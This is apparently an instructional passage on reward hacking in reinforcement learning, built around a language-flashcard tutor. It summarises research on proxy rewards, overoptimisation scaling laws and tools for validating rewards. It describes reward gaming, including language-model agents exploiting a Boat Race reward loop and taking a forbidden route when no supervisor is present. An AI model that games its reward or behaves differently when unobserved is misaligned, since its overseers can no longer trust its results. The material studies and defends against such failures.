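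Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. On the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), an unhackable pair of reward functions must either rank every policy identically or include a function that gives every policy the same return. On this set, no proxy is both simpler than the true reward and safe to optimise in every direction.

The reason is that expected return is linear in *visit counts*:

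$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The proxy and the true return are therefore both weighted sums of these counts, with different weights.

In the one-step example, the visit counts are the three action probabilities, so each policy is a point in a triangle. Policies with equal proxy reward lie along a straight line, and so do policies with equal learning gain. If those lines are not parallel, we can move from any point inside the triangle in a direction that raises proxy reward and lowers learning gain. If they are parallel, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. The same argument applies to longer lessons, but in more dimensions.

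Restricting the set of policies can change whether a proxy is hackable. If the tutor must always take the same action, only three policies are available, and the repaired proxy ranks them correctly. A cruder proxy that scores exercises 1 and the other two actions 0 is also unhackable, since it creates a tie but never reverses an order. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if such ties are allowed, every finite set of policies has some informative, unhackable proxy, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The designer's own proxy may not be one of them. The original proxy, which scores giving the answer at 1, is hackable even on this set of three.

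It doesn't help to consider only policies that come close to the maximum reward, or only policies that are deterministic apart from a little random exploration. The theorem still applies because both sets leave room to adjust the probabilities slightly in every direction. Removing an action is more effective. If the tutor cannot give answers, its policies differ only in how often they set exercises, and both rewards rise the more often they do.

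### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Few designers could meet such a strict standard. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead starts from what designers do in practice, which is to pick a proxy that correlates with the goal in behaviour they have seen. The paper defines a reward function as an *$r$-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

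The three-action tutor fits both parts of this definition. Its proxy has $r = 0.48$, and the policy that maximises it does worse than the base policy. The ten-candidate tutor also counts as hacking, but the five-candidate tutor does not, because its learning gain has fallen from the peak to 0.076 but is still above the base policy's 0.065. The definition therefore separates harm from missed improvement, and whether a tutor meets it depends on how good the base policy was.

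Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is a change in return relative to the base policy, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. For a single decision, it is the sum of $\pi(a)^2 / \pi_{\text{base}}(a)$ over the actions, minus 1.

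With three candidates, $\chi^2$ is 0.63 and the bound guarantees that the learning gain rises by at least 0.007; it actually rises by 0.013. With ten candidates, $\chi^2$ is 3.0 and the bound allows a fall of up to 0.006, close to the actual fall of 0.005. If the tutor always gives the answer, $\chi^2$ is 19 and the bound allows a loss larger than the entire original learning gain. The guarantee is therefore useful only near the base policy, which is why a common remedy penalises distance from it.

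To use the bound, a designer must know $r$, which requires measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the base policy's lessons. The bound also does not apply to any policy that takes actions the base policy never takes, because a correlation measured on old data includes no examples of those actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments, including simulators of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and a language model trained on a learned reward. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the true reward fell below the base policy's level when they optimised the proxy with no penalty for leaving that policy. For the language model, it fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

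### Goals with parts left out

The tutor's proxy failed because it overrated one action. A proxy can also fail because it leaves out part of the goal. For example, mean recall doesn't measure whether students can use several concepts together.

A proxy reward can sometimes omit part of the goal without harm. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward covers only two of them, the proxy may rank two cleaning plans as equal when one is better, but it never ranks the worse plan higher. If the reward covers only the attic, the proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is the better plan. In this example, an omission is harmless only if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room the reward covers.

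In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study proxies that omit parts of a goal when those parts compete for limited resources. In their model, the goal depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute beyond some point requires lowering another. They prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

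Their example is a recommender system with four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. The same arithmetic describes a 100-hour German course with four concepts, if a student's skill in each is the square root of the hours she spends on it, so that later hours add less than earlier ones. Suppose the goal is the sum of the four skills, but the reward counts only vocabulary and verb endings.

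The old course gave 9 hours each to vocabulary and verb endings and 41 hours each to word order and the case system, for a total skill of 18.8. As the tutor moves hours towards the two rewarded concepts, total skill rises to its maximum of 20, when all four concepts get 25 hours each. The tutor keeps moving hours because the proxy reward, which has risen from 6 to 10, is still rising. At the end, vocabulary and verb endings get 50 hours each, word order and the case system get none, and the proxy has risen to 14.1 while total skill has fallen to 14.1.

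Skill improves early on because one more hour of vocabulary at 9 hours adds about twice as much skill as one more hour of cases at 41 hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this ratio of skill gained to time spent an attribute's *sensitivity*. They prove that optimising the most sensitive attributes helps as long as the system moves only a short way and wastes no resources. Once the sensitivities are equal, moving further in the same direction does harm.

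Leaving breadth out of a tutor's reward can cause more than mild neglect, because the tutor gives any concept the reward omits as little time as it can, however important that concept is. If every sentence in the goal requires all four concepts, a student who can't use cases can't write any of those sentences, even after 50 hours of vocabulary practice.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which full optimisation drives the true reward below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Skill in a language can't fall below zero, so the loss in the German course has a limit. The model also assumes that attributes compete. If students practise vocabulary by writing whole sentences, they practise word order too, so a reward for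 vocabulary does less damage.

### Measurements from 2022

Two papers from 2022 measured the effect of increasing optimisation pressure. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the decision-making neural network, but also its training time, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations.

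For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and for four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys and the proxy was high average speed. Small networks learned to slow the traffic slightly so that cars could merge onto a motorway. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because some cars never arrived. Someone extrapolating from the small networks' behaviour would have had no reason to expect this strategy.

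Pan and colleagues also checked the correlation between proxy and true rewards. It was usually positive, and often strongly so, even when hacking occurred. The most highly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most, so the correlation helped predict hacking, but a positive correlation did not rule it out.

One of the five failures depends on a debatable choice of goal. In the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, from the viewpoint of a patient who could not afford much insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same kind of simulator, but made health the true reward and chose a proxy that prioritised saving money.

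*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the damage grows in language models. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to plot the full curve of damage is expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

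They then optimised answers against each proxy in two ways. One was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, like the tutor choosing among candidates. The other was reinforcement learning. To track how far a policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much its distribution of answers differs from the original one. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

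$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ sets how quickly damage builds up. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

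Reward models could withstand more optimisation if they were larger or had more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the policy had less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. This differs from the pattern in Pan and colleagues' simulators, although Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

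They explain the shape of the curves with four versions of Goodhart's law from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting high scores partly selects lucky noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point above average on the goal.
- *Extremal*: optimisation reaches cases unlike those in the data, where the old relationship no longer holds. A tutor that gives the answer 92% of the time is an example.
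- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal have a common cause, so raising one doesn't raise the other. Keen students may do more optional exercises and also learn more, but making the exercises compulsory won't make other students keen.
- *Adversarial*: the policy actively manipulates the measure.

Regressional noise makes gains smaller than the proxy suggests, but the true reward still rises with the proxy, so this noise can't explain a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal version. For example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher because longer answers were better in its training data, and then reward answers that are far too long. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial version and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

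Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results, with quality judged by another language model.

### Larger models and longer training

A more capable model may be better at both finding exploits and doing the intended task. Results from 2026 show both effects.

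*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned small grid-based games into text so that language models could play them. Each game has an observed reward, which the model trains on, and a hidden reward, which also reflects the designers' intention. In Boat Race, the model should complete laps of a track, but it receives the observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can collect the reward repeatedly by stepping onto a tile and back again.

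Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all of which performed near the bottom of the scale before training. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both earned an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race but a hidden reward near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. No model had shown a comparable gap between the two rewards before training. The two larger models had settled on stepping back and forth and never discovered the strategy of completing laps.

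In the Absent Supervisor game, a short route crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward measures performance by the designers' standard. At 7 billion parameters, two of three training runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. At 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between the two rewards as narrower in the larger model, although these rounded figures put it at about 15 for both. The larger model earned a higher hidden reward but still used the forbidden route.

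In a game that tests whether a model can cope with a changed layout, the reward matched the goal, and performance improved steadily with more training. The failures in other games were therefore not simply due to reinforcement learning being bad at grid games. However, these are small models in toy environments, and Çağatan and Zhao stopped the largest model's runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor before they had fully converged.

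Exploits can also persist in larger models when the average damage is small. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions. A weak language model graded their answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models provided a held-out measure. The trained models reached similar scores from the weak grader, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel. At every size, panel scores still peaked before the end of training. The final version's panel score was between 0.45% and 1.81% lower than the best version's, a divergence that a designer might reasonably accept.

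*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hacking became less common with larger models and with a better reward. Even in the most favourable combination of 32 billion parameters, the better reward and clean data, the hacking rate was 11.9%. Results for coding agents are also mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap shrank as capability increased but did not disappear, whereas *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only above a certain model size.

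The amount of optimisation that a proxy can withstand also depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added this to Gao and colleagues' picture. In their model, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence from the base policy. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation has no information left to use, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors instead.

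Extra data raises the ceiling only slightly, because logarithms grow slowly. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, raises it by a factor of about 1.4. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold scores far better than a straight line did, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

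### Are the theorems only about worst cases?

Skalse and colleagues prove that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never make that change. For example, the repaired tutor proxy is hackable because it scores explaining above the coin flip, even though the coin flip produces more learning. But a tutor that maximises the proxy always sets exercises, which is also the best policy for learning, so successful training would abandon both of the policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

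Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that their definition counts every reversal equally, including those that involve policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which no optimiser is likely to find. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, four of the nine proxies did no damage as agents grew more capable.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes three quantities that people in this debate tend to conflate: the largest gap between proxy and true reward among all available policies, the gap in the policies that optimisation actually reaches, and the largest fall in true reward during optimisation. A theorem about all available policies bounds the first. The other two depend on the search method and how long it runs. The tutor example shows this, since the tutor can come to always give the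 answer by different routes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is harder to dismiss in this way because, under their conditions, every process that fully maximises the proxy ends badly, whatever algorithm it uses. A designer can avoid this only by breaking one of the conditions, for example by stopping well short of the maximum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than a policy with no information about the goal, unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a proxy containing little information can be useful.

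Planning for the worst case can make a designer stop optimising too early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a rule for when to stop if the designer can limit how much the proxy and the true reward differ in direction. The rule protects against the worst true reward within that limit, but if the actual one is more favourable, stopping early misses further improvement. A designer who refused to optimise the three-action tutor at all would have kept the learning gain at 0.065 when 0.078 was available.

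Still, optimisation makes bad cases more likely than they would be by chance. Randomly changing the tutor's action probabilities would almost never produce a tutor that always gives the answer, but maximising the original proxy would do so every time. The risk depends on whether some harmful action scores higher on the proxy than the useful ones, and whether the search is strong enough to find it. An action that makes up only 5% of past lessons can decide the outcome even when the proxy and the goal are positively correlated in the data, and an action that never occurred in those lessons has no effect on the correlation.

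## Checking a reward function before training

Designers usually check a reward function by training a system on it. They watch what the system does, adjust the reward and train again until the behaviour looks right. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward this way (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*).

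Training is slow, though, and a bad result doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the algorithm failed to learn from it. Several faster checks need only the reward function and some example sessions.

### What trial and error misses

Booth and colleagues studied reward design in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a grid and water in another, and the agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

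They trained agents on 5,196 of these reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. To compare rankings they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When the discount factor went from 0.99 to 0.8, tau was only 0.07. Between pairs of different algorithms, compared on 107 reward functions, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A designer who tunes a reward by watching agents is therefore partly tuning it to the algorithm. (The scores cover the whole of training, so they reflect speed of learning as well as final behaviour.)

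Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour each to train the best agent they could. The game is tiny, but 53% of the experts submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Twenty-two of the experts tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked at least in the easiest placements. Of those 22, 15 had abandoned an earlier function that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms.

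Most experts (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each state was. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and keep drinking, collecting 0.3 step after step, even though each number seems defensible by itself. A learning algorithm maximises the total reward over a session, so designers need to compare whole sessions.

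### Ranking short histories

A *history* is a record of one session: what the tutor did and how the student answered. Before training anything, a designer can write a few histories by hand, ask teachers to rank them and see whether the reward ranks them the same way. Here are four invented ones, each with room for six flashcards and each starting with the same student:

| History | What happens | Correct answers | New words known a week later |
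|---|---|---|---|
| Teach | Two new words; she misses each once, then gets each right twice | 4 | 2 |
| Flood | Six new words, once each, all missed | 0 | 0 |
| Drill | Six words she already knew | 6 | 0 |
| Stop | The tutor ends the session at once | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the teachers rank them, from best to worst, as Teach, Flood, Drill, Stop. A reward for correct answers ranks Drill first instead. The designer can find this flaw in a few minutes by comparing the two rankings.

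Some published reward functions fail simple tests. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for the reward functions in nine papers on self-driving cars. Seven of the nine gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

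One reversed pair reveals a flaw but not how well the reward does overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for the whole ranking, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs of histories that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person.

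Four histories make six pairs. The reward for correct answers orders three pairs as the teachers do, reverses two (Teach–Drill and Flood–Drill) and ties one (Flood–Stop), so the coefficient is $1/\sqrt{6 \times 5} = 0.18$. A reward for new words known a week later orders three pairs as the teachers do and ties the other three, which gives $3/\sqrt{6 \times 3} = 0.71$. The second reward reverses no pairs, but it can't distinguish the three sessions in which the student learned nothing lasting. A designer might well accept those ties, so the individual pairs are worth reading alongside the score.

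The teachers' ranking can be wrong too. In Atkinson's German experiment, the students who gave the most correct answers during the session remembered the least a week later, and a teacher who saw only the session might have ranked that group first. Histories should include the result of a delayed test when the designer has one.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. Their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. Their task was easier than the one most designers face, because the "expert" ranking came from the game's own score, so the coefficient was based on the right answer.

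In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a person's preferences and a harder task, asking another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them could see which of two video clips an expert preferred and what return their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Landers trained on this group's final rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is large, but the groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Practitioners who saw the coefficient did only slightly less work, adjusting the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

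The same paper trains reward models directly on a smoothed version of the coefficient. This can produce good rewards, but the designer then needs new rankings for the check, because the old ones were used for training.

### Risk and the other sanity checks

Designers can also use histories to check how much risk a policy can take and still score well. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. This reward passes the parked-car test, but a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

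Knox and colleagues find the point where the reward is indifferent between a safe option $B$ and a gamble that ends well ($C$) with probability $p$ and badly ($A$) otherwise:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

Here $G$ is the return of a history. For the reward above, $p = 5/6$, so it favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the nine published rewards. Even the strictest favoured driving when the car crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, by a rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

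A tutor that sets a hard lesson risks making the student quit. Suppose an easy review earns 3, a successful hard lesson earns 10 and a student who quits earns 0. The two choices then have equal expected reward when the hard lesson succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, so the reward would favour the hard lesson even if it made two in three students quit. Few teachers would agree to that, and they can judge it without knowing any reinforcement learning.

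These tests belong to a list of eight sanity checks by Knox and colleagues. Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is a warning. The examples here are for a tutor:

| Check | What it might turn up |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A bonus for giving hints, which rewards a way of teaching instead of a result |
| Mismatched rankings | Drilling known words scores above teaching new ones |
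| Undesired risk tolerance | A hard lesson scores well even if most students quit |
| Learnable loopholes | Teaching a word twice earns more than teaching it once and keeping it |
| Missing attributes | Nothing in the reward depends on writing sentences |
| Redundant attributes | One success counts both as a correct answer and as a word mastered |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers changed the weights until a trained tutor looked right |
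| Incomplete description | Nobody wrote down the discount factor or when a session ends |

The first check is for *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for behaviour that looks helpful so that a system learns faster. Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly used reward shaping. For example, one penalised lane changes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

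*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also about driving, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards. According to the review, some of the checks are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. A flashcard tutor has far fewer kinds of action than a car has situations, so its designers can do more of the checks by hand.

### Loops that pay

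Suppose a tutor gets a reward of +1 each time a student learns a word and −1 each time the student forgets it. A student who learns the word, forgets it and relearns it earns the tutor 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the same as a student who learns it once and remembers it.

A designer might drop the penalty, perhaps because it seems unfair to blame a tutor for ordinary forgetting. The tutor would then earn 2 when a student forgets and relearns, but still only 1 when a student remembers. It could therefore earn more by not scheduling a review, so that the student forgets and has to relearn.

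To look for such loops, a designer can list the ways a student can leave a state and come back to it, then add up the rewards along each one. A positive total is suspicious if the student is no better off at the end. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar test for a history that looks wrong, in which the designer edits out the bad behaviour, changes nothing else and checks whether the return falls. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, describes a classic case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away.

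The penalty for forgetting closes the loop because it makes the reward depend on a *potential*, a number $\Phi(s)$ attached to each state $s$. For the tutor, this could be the number of words the student knows. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied added rewards of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They proved that adding such a term to any reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Without further knowledge of the environment, it is also the only kind of addition with this guarantee.

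With $\gamma = 1$, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the total is the last potential minus the first, and the total for any loop is zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, learning a word adds 0.9, forgetting it subtracts 1, and each step it stays known subtracts 0.1. Learning a word and forgetting it on the next step then gives $0.9 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0$. Plain rewards of +1 and −1 would give $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so they are not pure shaping under discounting.

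The guarantee can fail when sessions are short. After $T$ steps, shaping has added $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The first term fades only if the session is very long, and in a twenty-card session it can be a substantial reward for words known at the end. The designer may want that reward, but it is then part of the goal and needs the same scrutiny as the rest. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the session removes the term.

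The other term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, matters when teachers rank histories. It lowers the return of any history that starts with a knowledgeable student, whatever the tutor does. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for sessions without a fixed end, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the alignment coefficient only if the histories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Teachers should therefore compare sessions with the same student or with equally advanced students.

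### Measuring the distance to a trusted reward

Sometimes a designer already has a trusted reward, such as one based on teachers' assessments, that is too slow or expensive to use in training. The designer can then compute the alignment coefficient by using that reward, instead of a person, to rank the histories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards this way because training policies on them would take too many resources.

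Designers can also compare the reward functions themselves, transition by transition. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work well, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that ignores both scale and shaping and is computed in two steps.

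**Remove the shaping.** EPIC replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the designer chooses. If two rewards differ only by a potential, the result is the same for both.

The distance between the two rewards is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between their converted versions over a sample of transitions. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposites.

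In a simple example, a single word is either unknown (U) or known (K), $\gamma = 0.9$, and all four transitions are equally likely in the sample. The trusted reward gives 1 for every step that ends with the word known. One candidate reward gives +1 for learning the word and −1 for forgetting it, and the other gives the same +1 but no penalty for forgetting.

| Transition | Trusted | With penalty | Without penalty | Trusted, converted | With penalty, converted | Without penalty, converted |
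|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U to U | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.275 |
| U to K | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| K to U | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.225 |
| K to K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.225 |

Before conversion, the two candidates look about equally good, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.58 with the trusted reward. After conversion, the correlations are 1 and 0.10, so the distances are 0 and 0.67. The reward with the penalty is equivalent to the trusted reward at a tenth of the scale. The 0.1 left over from learning and forgetting a word is the reward for the one step on which the word was known. Without the penalty, the converted reward is positive for forgetting a word and negative for keeping it, and the loop is visible in the table.

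*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) converts the trusted reward just by subtracting the average, a shortcut it uses for rewards that depend only on the state reached.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits how much true reward a designer can lose by optimising the wrong function. The limit shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it is loose. For the candidate without the penalty, the limit is at least 300, although the largest possible return is 10.

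*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), introduced a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Otherwise it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from a reversal, as a share of the range of possible returns. A small distance therefore rules out a large reversal, and a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies has one. STARC distances are more useful than the theorem on unhackable rewards to a designer who can tolerate small reversals, because the theorem establishes only whether a reversal exists.

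To achieve this, STARC also accounts for how the environment behaves. If the student in the example never forgets, the transition from known to unknown never happens. Both candidates then reward learning the word as early as possible, as the trusted reward does, and all their STARC distances are zero. With the same sample, EPIC would still give the candidate without the penalty a distance of 0.67, because it counts the impossible transition. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

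For a tutor, however, "how the environment behaves" means how students learn and forget, which the designer can only predict with a student model. Bayesian knowledge tracing does not model forgetting, so a designer who used it to compute a STARC distance would approve the reward that lacks the penalty. With a forgetting-curve model, the designer would find the flaw.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing EPIC's first step exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. Estimates from samples can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance was 0. The estimates still put the five rewards they tested in the expected order, so a designer can use them to choose between candidates but shouldn't rely heavily on a single estimate.

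### Sessions that nobody sampled

All of these checks depend on which histories or transitions the designer includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this in a maze. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. On the movements of a random policy, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017. A reward learned from preferences was four times as far away, at 0.069. But agents trained on the learned reward earned an average true return of −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on Mirage earned −30.4. When Gleave and colleagues mixed random movements with those of an expert, the sample included the out-of-the-way spot and Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

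A learned reward can also have a low average error and still produce a bad tutor. Suppose the tutor can set an exercise, explain or give the answer, with learning gains of 0.10, 0.04 and 0, and the learned reward predicts the first two perfectly but gives 0.12 for the answer. If the old policy gave the answer 5% of the time, the average error under that policy is only 0.006. Yet a tutor that maximises this reward always gives the answer, and the student learns nothing. If the old policy had given the answer 1% of the time, the error would have been 0.0012 and the trained tutor just as bad. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a test set only shows how accurate a reward is on similar data, and optimisation moves the policy away from that data.

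The number of histories matters less than their variety. In Hungry Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 histories correlated highly with those from 1,200, but they had deliberately generated varied behaviour by using agents partly trained on different rewards. Recorded lessons can't expose a shortcut that doesn't appear in them. Designers can write a history by hand for each shortcut they can think of, but they need a search to find the others.

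## Training a tutor in simulation and examining how it teaches

Designers can train a tutor on a proxy reward just to find out how the reward fails. Training can uncover ways for the tutor to earn the reward without teaching well, and when the students are simulated, no real student learns less as a result.

Training a tutor in simulation is an old idea. In *ADVISOR*, Beck, Woolf and Beal (2000) hoped to make tutors cheaper to build by using machine learning to work out how to teach. Using this kind of training to test a reward mainly requires keeping better records.

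### Running the test

Suppose the designers of the German app want to test a reward for correct answers. They need simulated students whose answers and memories follow a student model. They then do the following:

1. Train the tutor on the proxy reward alone.
2. Try the tutor on new simulated students and log measures that the reward omits, such as recall a week after the session. This takes seconds, because the program can skip ahead a week and read the student's memory directly.
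3. Log the same measures for a tutor that acts at random, one that follows a fixed script and one trained directly on the simulated student's learning.
4. Repeat with more optimisation pressure and with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance events.
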